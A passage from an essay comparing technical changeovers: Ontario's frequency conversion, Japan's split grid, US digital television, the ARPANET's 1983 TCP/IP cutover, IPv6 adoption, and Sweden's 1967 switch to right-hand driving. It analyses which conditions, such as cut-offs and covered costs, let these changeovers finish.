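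The programme reportedly cost $352 million. Local histories report that it covered over a million premises and nearly seven million pieces of equipment. If those counts are right, it cost at most about $350 per premises and a little over $50 per item. The Ontario Scrapbook Hansard, a collection of newspaper reports of provincial debates, reports that the public system already had about 630,000 customers in 1935, so the count of premises is plausible. But both averages cover everything from kitchen clocks to factory motors, and if the total also includes work on Hydro's own plant, the crews spent less than $350 per customer on average.

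The conversion was a large expense even for Hydro. Allan's *Budget Statement* (1959) put the utility's capital construction since the end of 1945 at more than $1.8 billion, and the conversion cost about a fifth as much. Allan, the provincial treasurer, reported that Hydro had spent more than $25 million on conversion in 1958 and expected to spend only about $6 million in 1959, as the work was ending.

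### The mines that stayed on 25 cycles

Hydro let some large companies, mostly mines in the north-east of the province, stay on 25 cycles, which they chose to do because they had so much invested in 25-cycle machines. The Northern Miner's *Ontario Hydro plans 60-cycle conversion*, which probably dates from about 1990, judging by the companies it names, describes the plan to convert them. By then they had kept the old frequency for about thirty years after the main programme ended, and the plan allowed another five years for converting their equipment.

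By then most of that equipment was over fifty years old and nearing the end of its useful life. Hydro and more than half a dozen companies were negotiating how to share the cost of the conversion, which was likely to be up to $200 million. It would free 41 megawatts of capacity, partly through lower losses. The companies would have had to replace many of the old machines soon anyway, and they would also get a more reliable supply and lower bills, so the conversion was a better bargain than it looks at nearly $4,900 a kilowatt.

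Other exceptions lasted longer. Canadian Niagara Power, a private company, converted much of its network in 1957 and 1958 but kept generating at 25 cycles, according to Brock University Library's *modernization and the future*. Some 25-cycle generation near Niagara Falls survived until 2006. No law required the remaining customers to switch. NOTL Hydro, the utility in Niagara-on-the-Lake, explains that they had to because the suppliers of 25-cycle power were gradually closing.

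### What it costs to wait

Ontario changed over just before the number of machines to convert would have grown enormously. Hydro had about 220,000 rural customers at the start of 1949, according to Saunders, and 474,400 at the end of 1958, according to Allan. The power it could supply at peak times nearly doubled between 1951 and early 1959. These figures cover the whole province, including areas that already used 60 cycles, but they show how fast people were connecting homes and buying appliances. A refrigerator bought in a district that had already changed over would never need converting.

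If converting everything today costs *C* and the number of machines grows by a fraction *g* each year, converting everything after *T* years will cost *C*(1 + *g*)^*T*. At 8 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which the number of rural customers grew, the cost doubles in nine years. Even with savings earning 4 per cent interest, Hydro would have had to set aside about 46 per cent more than *C* in 1949 to pay for a conversion ten years later. The province would also have gone ten years without the benefits.

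The same formula helps to explain why waiting could make sense for the mines. Their 25-cycle machines were ageing, and much of their operation already ran on 60 cycles. Delay makes a conversion more expensive while the installed base is growing, but cheaper when *g* is zero or negative, because owners can replace each machine when it wears out.

The formula also assumes that the cost per machine stays the same. Year 2000 repairs became cheaper once software could do much of the work, but each washing machine had to be converted individually.

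### Japan in the 1920s

Japan uses 50 hertz north-east of Mount Fuji and 60 hertz to the south-west, a split that began with imported equipment. Neidhöfer recounts that American machines had already established 60 hertz in Japan when the Tokyo Electric Light Company installed six 50-hertz generators from the German firm AEG in 1896.

The boundary could still move after those purchases. In 1897 the Keage power station in Kyoto received four 50-hertz generators from Siemens, another German firm, but Kyoto is now in the 60-hertz half. Evidently an area could switch frequency while it had little equipment.

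*Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* examines why the rest of the country did not follow in the 1920s, when Germany was building a common grid. Both countries had people who saw the need for one, such as the Japanese electricity entrepreneur Matsunaga Yasuzaemon and his German counterpart Arthur Koepchen. The essay attributes the difference to politics. Japan's government was inconsistent about unifying the frequency, while Germany's provincial governments had clear plans for the grid. Opinion in Japan also favoured competition between electricity companies, whereas German utilities coordinated.

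This is probably part of the answer, but Germany also had an easier task. Neidhöfer shows that 50 hertz was already the usual choice there by about 1900, largely because AEG was so dominant. The German engineers' association recommended 25 or 50 hertz in 1902 and 50 alone from 1914, but made 50 a full standard only in 1930, long after most of the industry had adopted it. German planners in the 1920s could build a grid around a frequency nearly everyone already used. In Japan, choosing either frequency would have left half the country with machines built for the other one.

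Britain is a better test because it started with a more disordered mix of frequencies than Japan. In 1914 central London alone had 41 generating stations using eight different frequencies, and consultants recommended 50 hertz for the whole city. A national standard came only after the government created a central electricity body in the mid-1920s. That body began building a 50-hertz grid, but the work was not complete until after the Second World War. So a country with many frequencies could still unify them if one body had the authority to build the network. A law alone was not enough in Brazil, which decided in 1938 to move to 50 hertz within eight years but failed, then chose 60 hertz in 1964 and finished the change in 1978.

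Meanwhile, Japan's installed base was growing. By 1935, 89 per cent of its households had electricity. Homes that used it only for light bulbs would have been easy to convert, because bulbs work on either frequency, but conversion became harder as homes and factories added motors and other equipment.

In March 2012, a year after the earthquake and tsunami in eastern Japan, the government's Natural Resources and Energy Agency estimated that extending 60 hertz to the whole country would cost about 10 trillion yen, according to Kyodo News' *Unifying Japan's power frequencies would cost 10 trillion yen* (2012). That sum was for equipment belonging to the power suppliers, such as generators and transformers. The agency added that factories with their own generators or motors would have to replace equipment too, so the full cost would probably be higher.

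### Converters in place of unification

Older converters use a motor to turn a generator. A 25-cycle motor with ten poles turns 300 times a minute, and a generator with 24 poles on the same shaft produces 60-cycle current. Modern converters turn the alternating current into direct current, which has no frequency, and then back into alternating current at the other frequency, without a moving shaft. Japan has four converter stations along the boundary between its two halves.

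The converters are enough for everyday trade between east and west but can fall short in an emergency. Suppose the east suddenly lacks 10 gigawatts and the west has 8 to spare. If the converters can carry only 2, the other 6 stay in the west while the east has blackouts. *Electric Grid of Japan* links the split to the power system's fragility during the March 2011 disaster.

It is hard to say how much harm the split did in that disaster, because long lines also have limits and a single frequency would not have guaranteed that the power could get through. *Advancement of the Long-Term Transmission Expansion Plan for Achieving Carbon Neutrality* (Goto, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) describes the only link between the island of Kyushu and the rest of Japan, which has 60 hertz on both sides. Its wires could carry about 2.8 gigawatts, but the need to keep the frequency stable limits it to about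 1.5 gigawatts leaving Kyushu and sometimes to as little as 0.1 gigawatts going in. Even with a single frequency, Japan would still have needed strong lines between east and west.

Japan is now investing in links between regions. The national plan that Goto and colleagues helped to draft at the country's grid coordination body would add more than 15 gigawatts of capacity between regions for 6 to 7 trillion yen, with expected benefits of 420 to 730 billion yen a year. At that average cost, the 10 trillion yen for unification would buy 21 to 25 gigawatts. The comparison is rough, since the estimates are more than a decade apart and most of the plan's links join regions that already share a frequency. Still, it suggests that replacing every generator and transformer in half the country would be an expensive way to move more power between the two halves.

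The Itaipu dam, on the border between Brazil and Paraguay, shows that converters can work on a very large scale. The two countries own equal shares of its power, but Brazil uses 60 hertz and Paraguay 50. As a compromise, half the generators run at each frequency (Neidhöfer). Paraguay needs only a small part of its share, so the plant turns most of the surplus into direct current and sends it about 800 kilometres to São Paulo, where converters change it to 60 hertz.

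The cost of converters depends on how much power has to cross between the two systems, while the cost of unification depends on how much equipment people own. Japan has a lot of equipment, and each half of the country generates most of its own power, so converters are a reasonable substitute for unification. In Ontario, 60-cycle stations were going to supply a growing share of the power used by 25-cycle homes, so Hydro would have had to keep buying converters for as long as demand grew.

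## Digital television and Internet protocols

Ontario Hydro could change the frequency of a district's supply in an afternoon, but somebody still had to convert the clocks and washing machines. American television posed a similar problem in 2009. The government could order the stations it licensed to stop sending the analog signal, but the sets that received it belonged to millions of households. Congress offered those households coupons for converter boxes instead of sending crews to do the work.

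### The end of analogue television

For several years, most American stations broadcast everything in both analogue and digital form. Digital signals use the radio spectrum more efficiently, so ending analogue broadcasts would free channels 52 to 69 for emergency services and for mobile companies, which would bid for their share at auction. A 2005 law barred full-power stations from broadcasting in analogue after 17 February 2009.

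According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* (2009), about 85 per cent of households had cable, satellite or a similar service, and any set connected to it would keep working. The broadcasters' association estimated that another 19.6 million households relied entirely on aerials and analogue sets. About 69 million televisions, including unconnected spare sets in cable and satellite homes, would stop working unless their owners bought a converter box for each, at $40 to $70.

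Congress paid part of the cost of converter boxes. From January 2008, any household could request two $40 coupons, each good for one box and valid for 90 days. The money came from auctioning the old channels, so the companies that bought the spectrum in effect helped compensate the viewers who had to switch.

The law capped the total value of the coupons at $1.34 billion, enough for 33.5 million coupons at $40 each. A coupon counted against the cap from the day the government issued it. If nobody used it within 90 days, the $40 went back into the fund.

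GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (2008) found that only 9 per cent of households had applied for coupons by June 2008, although up to 35 per cent had at least one set that the change might affect. In September 2008, GAO warned that applications would surge as the date approached, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the coupon programme, had no specific plan for this. The surge came in the last two months of the year. On 4 January 2009 the programme reached the cap, and later applicants had to join a waiting list.

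The government had not spent all the money, however. Gomez (2009) told Congress in *Testimony of Acting Assistant Secretary Gomez on the Digital Television Transition* that people still held 14 million valid coupons on 17 February. Those coupons tied up $560 million, while filling the waiting list at its peak of 4.2 million coupons would have cost $168 million. About a third of the coupons sent out by late March had expired unused. If the same share of the 14 million expired, that would free about $187 million, enough for everyone on the list. But some of that money would not come back until May, and the programme had reached its cap only six weeks before the cut-off.

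### The trial in Wilmington

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had arranged a trial in Wilmington, North Carolina, where most stations ended analogue broadcasting for good at noon on 8 September 2008. About 14,000 of the area's roughly 180,000 households relied on aerials. Viewers who had not prepared saw a screen that explained the change and told them where to get help.

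The FCC's helpline took 1,828 calls in five days. Only 5 per cent of callers had not heard about the change. Another 18 per cent could not get their converter boxes to work, and 23 per cent had trouble with aerials or reception. The largest group, 30 per cent, lived outside the Wilmington area and had lost the city's NBC station, whose digital signal did not reach as far as the analogue one.

More publicity could not have solved most of these problems. A weak analogue signal gives a fuzzy picture that people can still watch, but a weak digital signal gives no picture. The FCC estimated that about 5 per cent of viewers with aerials might need a new one for this reason. After Wilmington, officials put less effort into announcing the date and more into persuading people to try their boxes early.

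Wilmington was a small market, and the FCC had prepared it with unusual care, so public awareness there was probably higher than it would be before a national switch-off. The trial also took place four months before the coupons ran out, so it revealed the technical problems but not the coupon shortage.

### Four more months

A month before the cut-off, the audience research firm Nielsen estimated that 6.5 million households were completely unprepared. President-elect Obama's advisers had already asked Congress to consider a postponement. Opponents objected that years of advertising had taught people to expect the cut-off on 17 February, and that stations would have to pay to run two transmitters for longer. The outgoing Commerce Secretary, Carlos Gutierrez, proposed keeping the date and giving NTIA another $250 million in spending authority so it could send out coupons at once.

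Gutierrez's plan was cheaper, but it came very late. Coupons could take 21 working days to arrive. Even if Congress had approved the money on 14 January, the day he wrote, some people would have received their coupons only a few days before the cut-off, and they would still have had to buy and connect a box.

Congress moved the cut-off from 17 February to 12 June, in a law that Obama signed six days before the old date. A separate law, signed on 17 February, provided the extra coupon money as part of a $650 million grant. NTIA cleared the waiting list by late March and began sending coupons by first-class mail, which cut the longest delivery times to about nine working days.

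Nielsen's surveys show how many households were still completely unready:

| Date | Share of TV households |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | 9.6% |
| December 2008 | 6.8% |
| January 2009 | 5.7% |
| 15 February 2009 | 4.4% |
| 15 March 2009 | 3.6% |
| 10 May 2009 | 2.9% |
| 7 June 2009 | 2.5% |

The share of households that were unready fell by 1.3 percentage points in roughly the last month before the original February date, but by only 1.9 points in the sixteen weeks after it. People prepared faster when they expected the signal to end in February than they did once they had until June. About 2.8 million households were still unready in June. A February switch-off would have cut off about 5 million, so the delay kept about 2 million households from losing their television signal.

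Some of those 2 million would have bought a box within days of losing their picture, so the lasting benefit was smaller. These figures also cannot separate the effect of the extra time from that of the extra money. But many of the households had applied for help that the government had promised and not delivered, and a February cut-off would have penalized them for NTIA's poor planning.

The delay also meant that stations switched on different dates. Congress let stations that met certain conditions end analogue broadcasts early, and 417 did so on 17 February, the original deadline. About 790 had stopped before 12 June, the new deadline, and the remaining 971 stopped that day. Gomez thought the staggered dates helped because the helplines did not have to deal with the whole country at once. They did little harm because stations were already sending digital signals, which a converter box could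 receive whether or not the analogue broadcasts had ended.

In the week of the final switch-off, the FCC's helpline received over 900,000 calls. As in Wilmington, most callers knew about the change but could not get the equipment to work. On 14 June, 28 per cent wanted help with a converter box, 26 per cent could not receive a particular station and 23 per cent had wider reception problems. The FCC had used the extra months to hire more operators and arrange free home visits by contractors.

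Postponing a deadline can lead people to expect another postponement, a risk the European Union has since taken by delaying some of its AI rules. A second delay of the American switchover would have been harder to justify because companies and emergency services were waiting for the channels, almost half the stations had already stopped broadcasting in analog, and the coupon shortage was over.

The cut-off also did not apply to low-power local stations, and some Mexican stations expected to keep broadcasting in analogue until 2021. Households near the border could watch these Mexican stations without switching to digital. Partly for fear of losing these viewers, the Senate passed a bill in 2008 to let American stations within 50 miles of Mexico keep their analogue signals until 2013, but it had not become law by the cut-off.

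### The ARPANET on 1 January 1983

In 1969 the US Defense Department began building the ARPANET, a computer network for its researchers. Each site connected its computers, known as hosts, to a small machine called an IMP, which exchanged messages with the IMPs at other sites. The hosts needed a common set of rules, or protocol, to understand one another. The original protocol, NCP, worked only within the ARPANET. During the 1970s the department also built radio and satellite networks, and researchers designed two new protocols, TCP and IP, to carry messages across all these networks.

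The department made TCP/IP its standard in April 1980. That July, Haughney (1980) told the people responsible for each site, in the *ARPANET Newsletter*, that the new protocols would replace NCP over the next three years and that they might want to start budgeting for the software. By then Vint Cerf, one of the designers, had spent years getting programmers to write versions of TCP/IP for as many kinds of computer as possible. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, Cerf (2009) recalled that he pushed for a compulsory change only once those versions existed.

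*NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) called for every site to begin work by 1 January 1982, the last site to finish that November, and NCP to end on 1 January 1983. In the meantime, hosts that ran only NCP could reach hosts that ran only TCP through a few relay machines that ran both. A user would log in to the relay and from there to the distant host. To copy a file, the user moved it to the relay and then to its destination.

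Relays could have become overloaded. Postel estimated the load by multiplying the number of old-only hosts by the number of new-only hosts, since each such pair would need a relay to communicate. A host that ran both protocols needed no relay, so he did not count it.

| Date | Both protocols | Old only | New only | Relay load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 20 | 178 | 2 | 356 |
| May 1982 | 60 | 135 | 25 | 3,375 |
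| September 1982 | 100 | 85 | 45 | 3,825 |
| December 1982 | 155 | 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 31 December 1982 | 170 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

If the original 200 hosts had instead split at once into two equal groups, the load would have been 10,000. Postel called these numbers speculative, but they show why the plan encouraged dual running during 1982 and could end it on a fixed day.

Some people doubted that anyone could enforce the date. In a mailing-list digest by Muuss and Postel, Postel answered a claim that there was no technical way to make sites give up NCP. He replied that the two protocols used different channel numbers, so a simple change to the IMPs' program would let them recognise and discard NCP messages.

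The network's managers used this method to show that they were serious. They announced that NCP would be shut off for four hours on 1 October 1982, 24 hours on 15 November, and 48 hours on 13 and 14 December. In *How the Internet Came to Be*, Cerf (1993) instead recalled one day in the middle of the year and two in the autumn. The newsletters from 1982 are more reliable on the dates, and Carnegie Mellon University notices preserved in *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982) match them for October and December. Rudy Nedved, one of the university's computer staff, had to post a correction because he had assumed that the October test, which was on a Friday, would fall on a weekend.

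Each trial let unprepared sites experience the effects of the January changeover while they still had time to act. It also made the date believable and showed that a site even one day late would lose its connection for that day.

Even so, many sites were not ready. *Who Talks TCP?* (Smallberg, 1982) reports that, of the 130 hosts the network's directory listed as offering remote login over TCP, 73, or 56 per cent, accepted a connection on 22 December. At Carnegie Mellon, Howard Wactlar reported the next day that he had reasonably stable communication with only a handful of sites. The university's Unix machines were ready, but the software for another type of computer had come out only on 15 December, and the staff could not say when they would have any for a third type. Cerf's account of finished software therefore needs some qualification, because some sites were still waiting for a working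 version even though the protocols were a settled standard.

Andrew Malis wrote the code that enforced the cut-off. He gave each connection on the IMPs a setting that allowed or blocked NCP, and on New Year's Day he blocked it for every host without an exemption. In *Question*, Malis (2020) recalled taking calls from unhappy site managers, who "had been warned many times". He told them how to apply for an exemption.

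An applicant had to justify the request, give a schedule for converting and list the other hosts it needed to reach. By 13 January the managers had exempted 44 connections, two of them only for testing. All but one of the exemptions had an end date, usually 1 February and never later than 1 May. The list included the Network Information Center's own computer, which had sent the warnings. The University of Delaware ran a relay for mail between the two groups.

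Smallberg repeated the survey on 11 January, when 105 of 147 listed hosts (71 per cent) accepted a connection. In his February survey, 181 of 234 did (77 per cent). Some of the other hosts were switched off or unreachable, so these percentages understate how many had converted. Alex McKenzie, another ARPANET engineer, later wrote that the change was complete by June, though Malis remembered a few hosts still using NCP at the end of the year.

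The switch to TCP/IP went very differently at different sites. In *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, Braden called the day mostly a non-event for the central computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, which had run a prototype of the new protocols for years. At another Californian institute, Dan Lynch worked around the clock for several days to fix the software on its machines.

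Malis (2023), in *Memories of Flag Day?*, thought NCP would have lasted much longer without the cut-off. He enforced the change himself, so he was not a neutral judge, but the surveys support his view. After a year of notice and several trials, only a little over half the listed hosts were answering nine days before the deadline.

### Two versions of the Internet Protocol

The version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, IPv4, is still in use. Its addresses are 32 binary digits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, ample for a network of a couple of hundred computers but too few for a worldwide Internet. In the 1990s engineers specified a replacement, IPv6, but nobody set a date for switching to it. IPv6 addresses are 128 binary digits long, which allows more devices than anyone could plausibly connect.

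IPv4 and IPv6 computers cannot communicate directly. Every packet carries the addresses of its sender and its destination, and an IPv4 packet has room for only 32 binary digits in each. An IPv6 address is too long to fit, so an IPv4 computer cannot send a reply to an IPv6 computer. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), a post from the organisation that hands out Internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, explains that engineers knew this from the start. They looked for a protocol that would be compatible with IPv4 as it was, but found nothing that worked.

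Most networks that adopt IPv6 therefore run both versions or pay for translation between them. Either way, they must keep some form of IPv4 for as long as their customers want to reach anyone who has only IPv4. They pay for IPv6 immediately, but when they can save money by dropping IPv4 depends on everyone else. Running the old and new protocols together on the ARPANET had the same drawback, but was planned to last only a year.

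The shortage of addresses might have served as a deadline, but engineers found a way for many devices to share one address. When a laptop and a phone in the same house open a web page, the home router sends both requests from its own public address and attaches a different port number to each. It keeps a table of which port belongs to which device and uses it to deliver the replies. Internet providers can do the same for whole neighbourhoods. An address has 65,536 ports, so a provider that allots 1,000 to each household can serve about 65 households with one address.

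Address sharing turned the shortage of IPv4 addresses into a gradual expense. A provider that runs short can buy more equipment and share its addresses among more customers, who may never notice. APNIC points out that this makes IPv4 networks complicated too, so the old protocol is less cheap and simple than its defenders suggest. But a provider that has already paid for the equipment has good reason to keep using it.

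On 28 March 2026, Google measured 50.10 per cent of its users connecting over IPv6, the first time the share had passed half. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) notes that the share had reached 49.56 per cent in June 2025 and then stayed below half for months. APNIC's figure for IPv6 use in April was 42 per cent.

The two results probably differ because Google and APNIC combine countries differently. Google reports the share of people using its services who have IPv6. APNIC tests users through online advertisements, works out a share for each country and weights it by the number of Internet users there. Suppose one country has 100 million Internet users, 70 per cent of them with IPv6, and another has 300 million, 30 per cent of them with IPv6. A website with equal numbers of visitors from each will measure 50 per cent, while weighting by the number of Internet users gives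 40 per cent. For individual countries, Google's and APNIC's results generally agree.

Those national results vary widely. Ford gives 73 per cent for France and 10 per cent for neighbouring Spain, so the technology itself cannot explain Spain's low figure. India has reached 72 per cent, helped by Reliance Jio, a mobile company that built a very large network around IPv6. IPv6 can be the cheaper choice for a new company, which has no old equipment to protect and would have to obtain scarce IPv4 addresses. An Ontario household buying its first refrigerator after its district had changed frequency was in a similar position.

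Governments have tried to use their purchasing to create some pressure to adopt IPv6. In 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to get their main networks ready for IPv6 by June 2008, and purchasing rules later required new network equipment to support it. In 2020 the same office set a target for 80 per cent of the networked devices on federal systems to use IPv6 alone by the end of September 2025. Buying equipment that could use IPv6 had evidently not led agencies to give up IPv4.

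These purchasing rules gave manufacturers a reason to build IPv6 into their products, which lowered the cost for later buyers. Their effect on the public Internet is hard to separate from that of growing mobile networks, and they did not apply to the providers and websites that serve ordinary users. Federal purchasing had likewise done little to spread metric goods outside construction.

### Who can switch off the old standard

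To end analogue television, the FCC had to give orders to about 1,760 stations, each of which needed a licence, rather than persuade 19.6 million households to give it up. The ARPANET's managers had even more direct control, since Malis could block a host's messages in the old protocol without anyone at the site doing anything. In both cases a single authority controlled something that everyone on the old standard depended on.

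That power did not make people ready, because viewers still needed converter boxes and aerials, and some ARPANET sites needed software that did not yet exist. Both authorities had to make concessions. Congress postponed the deadline for every station that wanted more time, although only particular households were unready. The ARPANET's managers kept their deadline but gave individual hosts a few more weeks. They could do this because they knew every host and could control each one separately.

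By the time IPv6 arrived, nobody had comparable power over the Internet. In January 1993, Cerf counted over 1.3 million computers on more than 10,000 networks, up from a couple of hundred computers ten years earlier. Each network's owner could stop using IPv4 only on its own network, and doing so would cut it off from everyone who still relied on IPv4.

Broadcasters and websites lose less of their audience by dropping an old standard once fewer people depend on it. When 417 television stations ended analog broadcasts in February 2009, about 4.4 per cent of households nationwide were completely unready for digital television. A website that dropped IPv4 in 2026 would lose about half its visitors, if they resembled Google's users. One reader of APNIC's post calculated that IPv6 use has grown by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace, the share of users without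 IPv6 would fall to 4.4 per cent around 2040, but growth over the past year was slower, according to Google's figures.

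## What separated the changeovers that finished from those that stalled

The ARPANET's managers could switch off the old protocol, and nobody can do that to IPv4. But those two changeovers also differed in size and cost, so one contrast cannot show which difference mattered. Marking every case against the same list helps. The cases so far suggest eight conditions:

- Settled standard: people can build and test to the target before the date.
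- Firm decision: those in charge have committed themselves publicly and are no longer debating whether to change.
- Common date: everyone concerned is to switch on a single announced day.
- Cut-off: after a stated date, the old standard is unlawful or stops working.
- Coordinating body: an organisation has the job of planning the change and informing people.
- Costs covered: somebody else pays, or competitors all bear the cost at about the same time, so nobody loses by going first.
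- Checkable finish: outsiders can tell who has switched and when the job is done.
- Authority: a decision-maker could, if it chose, bind everyone whose refusal would spoil the change.

In the table, the first six changeovers finished, although American television was four months late. The last five stalled or never properly began.

| Case | Standard | Decision | Date | Cut-off | Body | Costs | Check | Authority | Reasons |
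|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British decimal currency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firms paid for their own machines, but all had to convert within months of each other |
| Australian shops, after compulsion | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dates varied by state, but the law bound every competing shop |
| Year 2000 repairs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | The calendar set the date; each firm decided for itself how much to do, and early starters paid more |
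| Ontario's frequency | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Districts changed one at a time at Hydro's expense; some mines and a private company kept 25 cycles |
| American digital television | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Congress moved the date, coupons ran out for a time, and the law did not cover low-power or Mexican stations |
| ARPANET, 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Sites converted their own computers, with relays to help them |
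| British shops and metric units, 1975–80 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ministers wanted the change but withdrew the orders that would have enforced its dates |
| Australian shops, before compulsion | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The states had not yet used their power, so holdouts won customers |
| American metrication from 1975 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Congress left the choice to the market, and its Metric Board could not promote either system |
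| Japan's frequencies | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | The government never settled on one frequency, and competing companies owned the networks |
| IPv6 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Registries encourage it, but each network decides for itself and must keep paying for IPv4 |

### Which conditions did the work

The changeovers that finished differed consistently from those that stalled in two ways. All of the finished ones had a cut-off, and none of the stalled ones did. In the finished cases, somebody also at least partly covered or equalised the costs, whereas in the stalled ones, a party that moved early was worse off than one that waited.

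The other columns are less informative. Only Japan lacked a settled standard, so the lack of one cannot explain the other four failures, though a settled standard may still be necessary. British shops stalled even though they had a coordinating body and anyone could check whether they had converted by reading a price ticket. Australian shops also failed to convert before they were compelled to, despite a firm government decision.

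The result for cut-offs is somewhat circular, because the changeover is more or less over once the old pennies are no longer money. We still need to explain how a government comes to set a cut-off that it can keep. Announcing a deadline is not enough, since Brazil decided in 1938 to unify its mains frequency within eight years and failed.

Pairs of similar cases are better evidence than the table as a whole. Britain's changeovers to decimal currency and metric shop prices are closely matched. The same shopkeepers faced both within a decade, the public suspected both of raising prices, and each had a board that could advise businesses but not compel them. Public suspicion and weak boards therefore can't explain why the currency changeover took less than seven months while metric pricing of loose food took until 2000.

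In 1978 the government nearly tested the effect of a legal cut-off alone. The previous year, seventeen consumer organisations had agreed that carpets and fabrics should have an early legal cut-off on 30 July 1978, the date the trade had accepted (Hansard, 1977). On 23 March 1978 a minister told MPs he was "completely satisfied" that the order had the general support of consumer and retail organisations (Hansard, 1978). Less than eight weeks later Roy Hattersley, the minister in charge of prices, dropped it, citing "some apprehension" about legal sanctions against retailers. In the same statement, recorded in Hansard, he confirmed that the government still wanted shops to use only metric units and hoped they would do so voluntarily on "broadly the same target dates".

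Retailers still had the same standard, the same board and much the same dates, but no longer had a cut-off. By October 1979 none of their associations would recommend going ahead. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the cut-off, because the government's retreat must also have made it look less committed.

The two reforms also differed in a way unrelated to law. Metric prices looked higher than imperial ones, so a shop lost customers by switching early, while decimal prices had no such drawback. Comparing Australia's shops before and after compulsion avoids this problem, because a price per kilogram looked just as high in both periods. The trade, the customers and the board were the same too. Voluntary programmes failed in three states, and compulsory ones then worked. By the late 1970s Australians had also had several years to get used to Celsius and kilometres, which may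 have helped. But New Zealand's last holdouts also switched after the law changed.

The Metric Conversion Board limited its lesson to trades in "a fiercely competitive situation", which seems right because a cut-off matters most where a holdout can take business from those who switch. According to the Metrication Board, Britain's main tobacco manufacturers moved all their packaged pipe and rolling tobacco to metric sizes by the end of June 1979 without any legal requirement. These manufacturers were few, and smokers compared the prices of packets.

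In both Internet changeovers, the new protocol was incompatible with the old one, and engineers had specified it in advance. The ARPANET's switching machines rejected the old protocol and returned a message that communication was "administratively prohibited", according to the trade news site BTW Media. The site also points out that relay operators carried much of the burden of connecting old and new hosts before the deadline, and that this burden then shifted to the sites that had not converted. With IPv6, the burden stays on the networks that have converted.

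Postel's plan also required anyone connecting a new host to install only the new protocol, so the number of hosts using the old one stopped growing a year before the cut-off. Australia similarly banned the sale of new imperial scales. By contrast, a new network today still needs a way to reach IPv4, even if it otherwise uses only IPv6.

The Defense Department did not control every computer involved. Of the 328 addresses in a February 1983 survey, 128 belonged to networks other than the ARPANET, and the department could not order some of those networks to convert. Controlling the ARPANET was enough, because the other networks wanted to reach it.

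Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, recalled in *What's going on with IPv6?* (2025) that in the early 1990s nobody could conceive of the move to IPv6 taking more than five years. He now projects that it will finish in 2045, about fifty years after it began. That projection assumes steady growth, but APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) describes American adoption as flat since it reached about 50 per cent in 2017. The comparison with ARPANET's 1983 changeover is limited because a few hundred hosts are easier to move than billions of devices under any rules. IPv4's users could also put off the change by sharing addresses, which ARPANET sites could not do.

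### Successes that lacked a condition

Ontario completed its changeover without a common date, and British shopkeepers converted their tills without compensation. Organisations repaired their software for the year 2000 without any one body having authority over them all, but no one could extend their deadline.

A changeover can therefore finish without meeting all eight conditions. A common date, a coordinating body and payment for the work each make it safe to switch in a different way, and one can sometimes replace another. A cut-off is harder to replace when refusing to switch is profitable.

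### Sweden changes sides, 3 September 1967

A list drawn from a set of cases will fit those cases. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right was not one of the cases used to make this list.

A member of the Swedish parliament first proposed moving traffic from the left to the right in the 1920s. In a non-binding referendum in October 1955, 83 per cent of voters voted to keep driving on the left and 15.5 per cent voted to switch, on a turnout of 53 per cent. In May 1963 parliament voted for the change anyway, by almost six to one. Sweden's land neighbours all drove on the right, cross-border traffic was growing quickly, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which gave drivers a poor view when overtaking.

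Delay made Sweden's changeover more expensive. According to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, officials put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million by 1967. The estimate doubled about every four and a half years, partly because of inflation and partly because Sweden kept building roads, buses and junctions for driving on the left.

A special vehicle tax from 1964 to 1967 covered nearly all of the cost, though owners had to buy their own new headlamps. A six-person national commission ran the work, with two advisory groups of ten. Crews replaced or added about 220,000 signs and covered many of the new ones until the day of the change. Road markings were harder to hide, so the authorities painted the new ones white and told drivers to obey the old yellow ones until then. About 1,650 buses had doors on both sides.

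The planners decided against letting people practise driving on the right, because in simulations, drivers who switched from left to right and back again made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left. Trial shutdowns helped the ARPANET's sites prepare, but computers don't form habits that persist after a trial.

Most of Sweden stopped traffic for five hours early on a Sunday morning, and Stockholm stopped it for 28 hours. Drivers still on the road had to stop at 4.50 am, cross to the other side of the road, wait ten minutes and drive on slowly (Popular Science). The police recorded 157 accidents nationwide that day, few of them serious. Speed limits were lower for the first weeks, and nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at crossings.

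Sweden met all eight conditions and finished on the day it had chosen, as the list would predict. But it is a fairly easy test, because a driver who stayed on the left after everyone else had moved would gain nothing and might die, so there were no holdouts to defeat. A case that met only half of the conditions would tell us more, which makes the decades before 1963 useful. Everyone already knew what driving on the right meant, and parliament had the same authority, but it had not decided to switch or set a date, and traffic stayed on the left.

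### Whether the roads became safer

Road deaths fell by 18 per cent in 1967 and then rose again. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015), the official Swedish statistics, also gives figures for the neighbouring countries, which had no such change:

| Year | Deaths in Sweden | Deaths in Finland, Norway and Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,313 | 2,482 |
| 1966 | 1,313 | 2,564 |
| 1967 | 1,077 | 2,530 |
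| 1968 | 1,262 | 2,514 |
| 1969 | 1,275 | 2,692 |
| 1970 | 1,307 | 2,823 |

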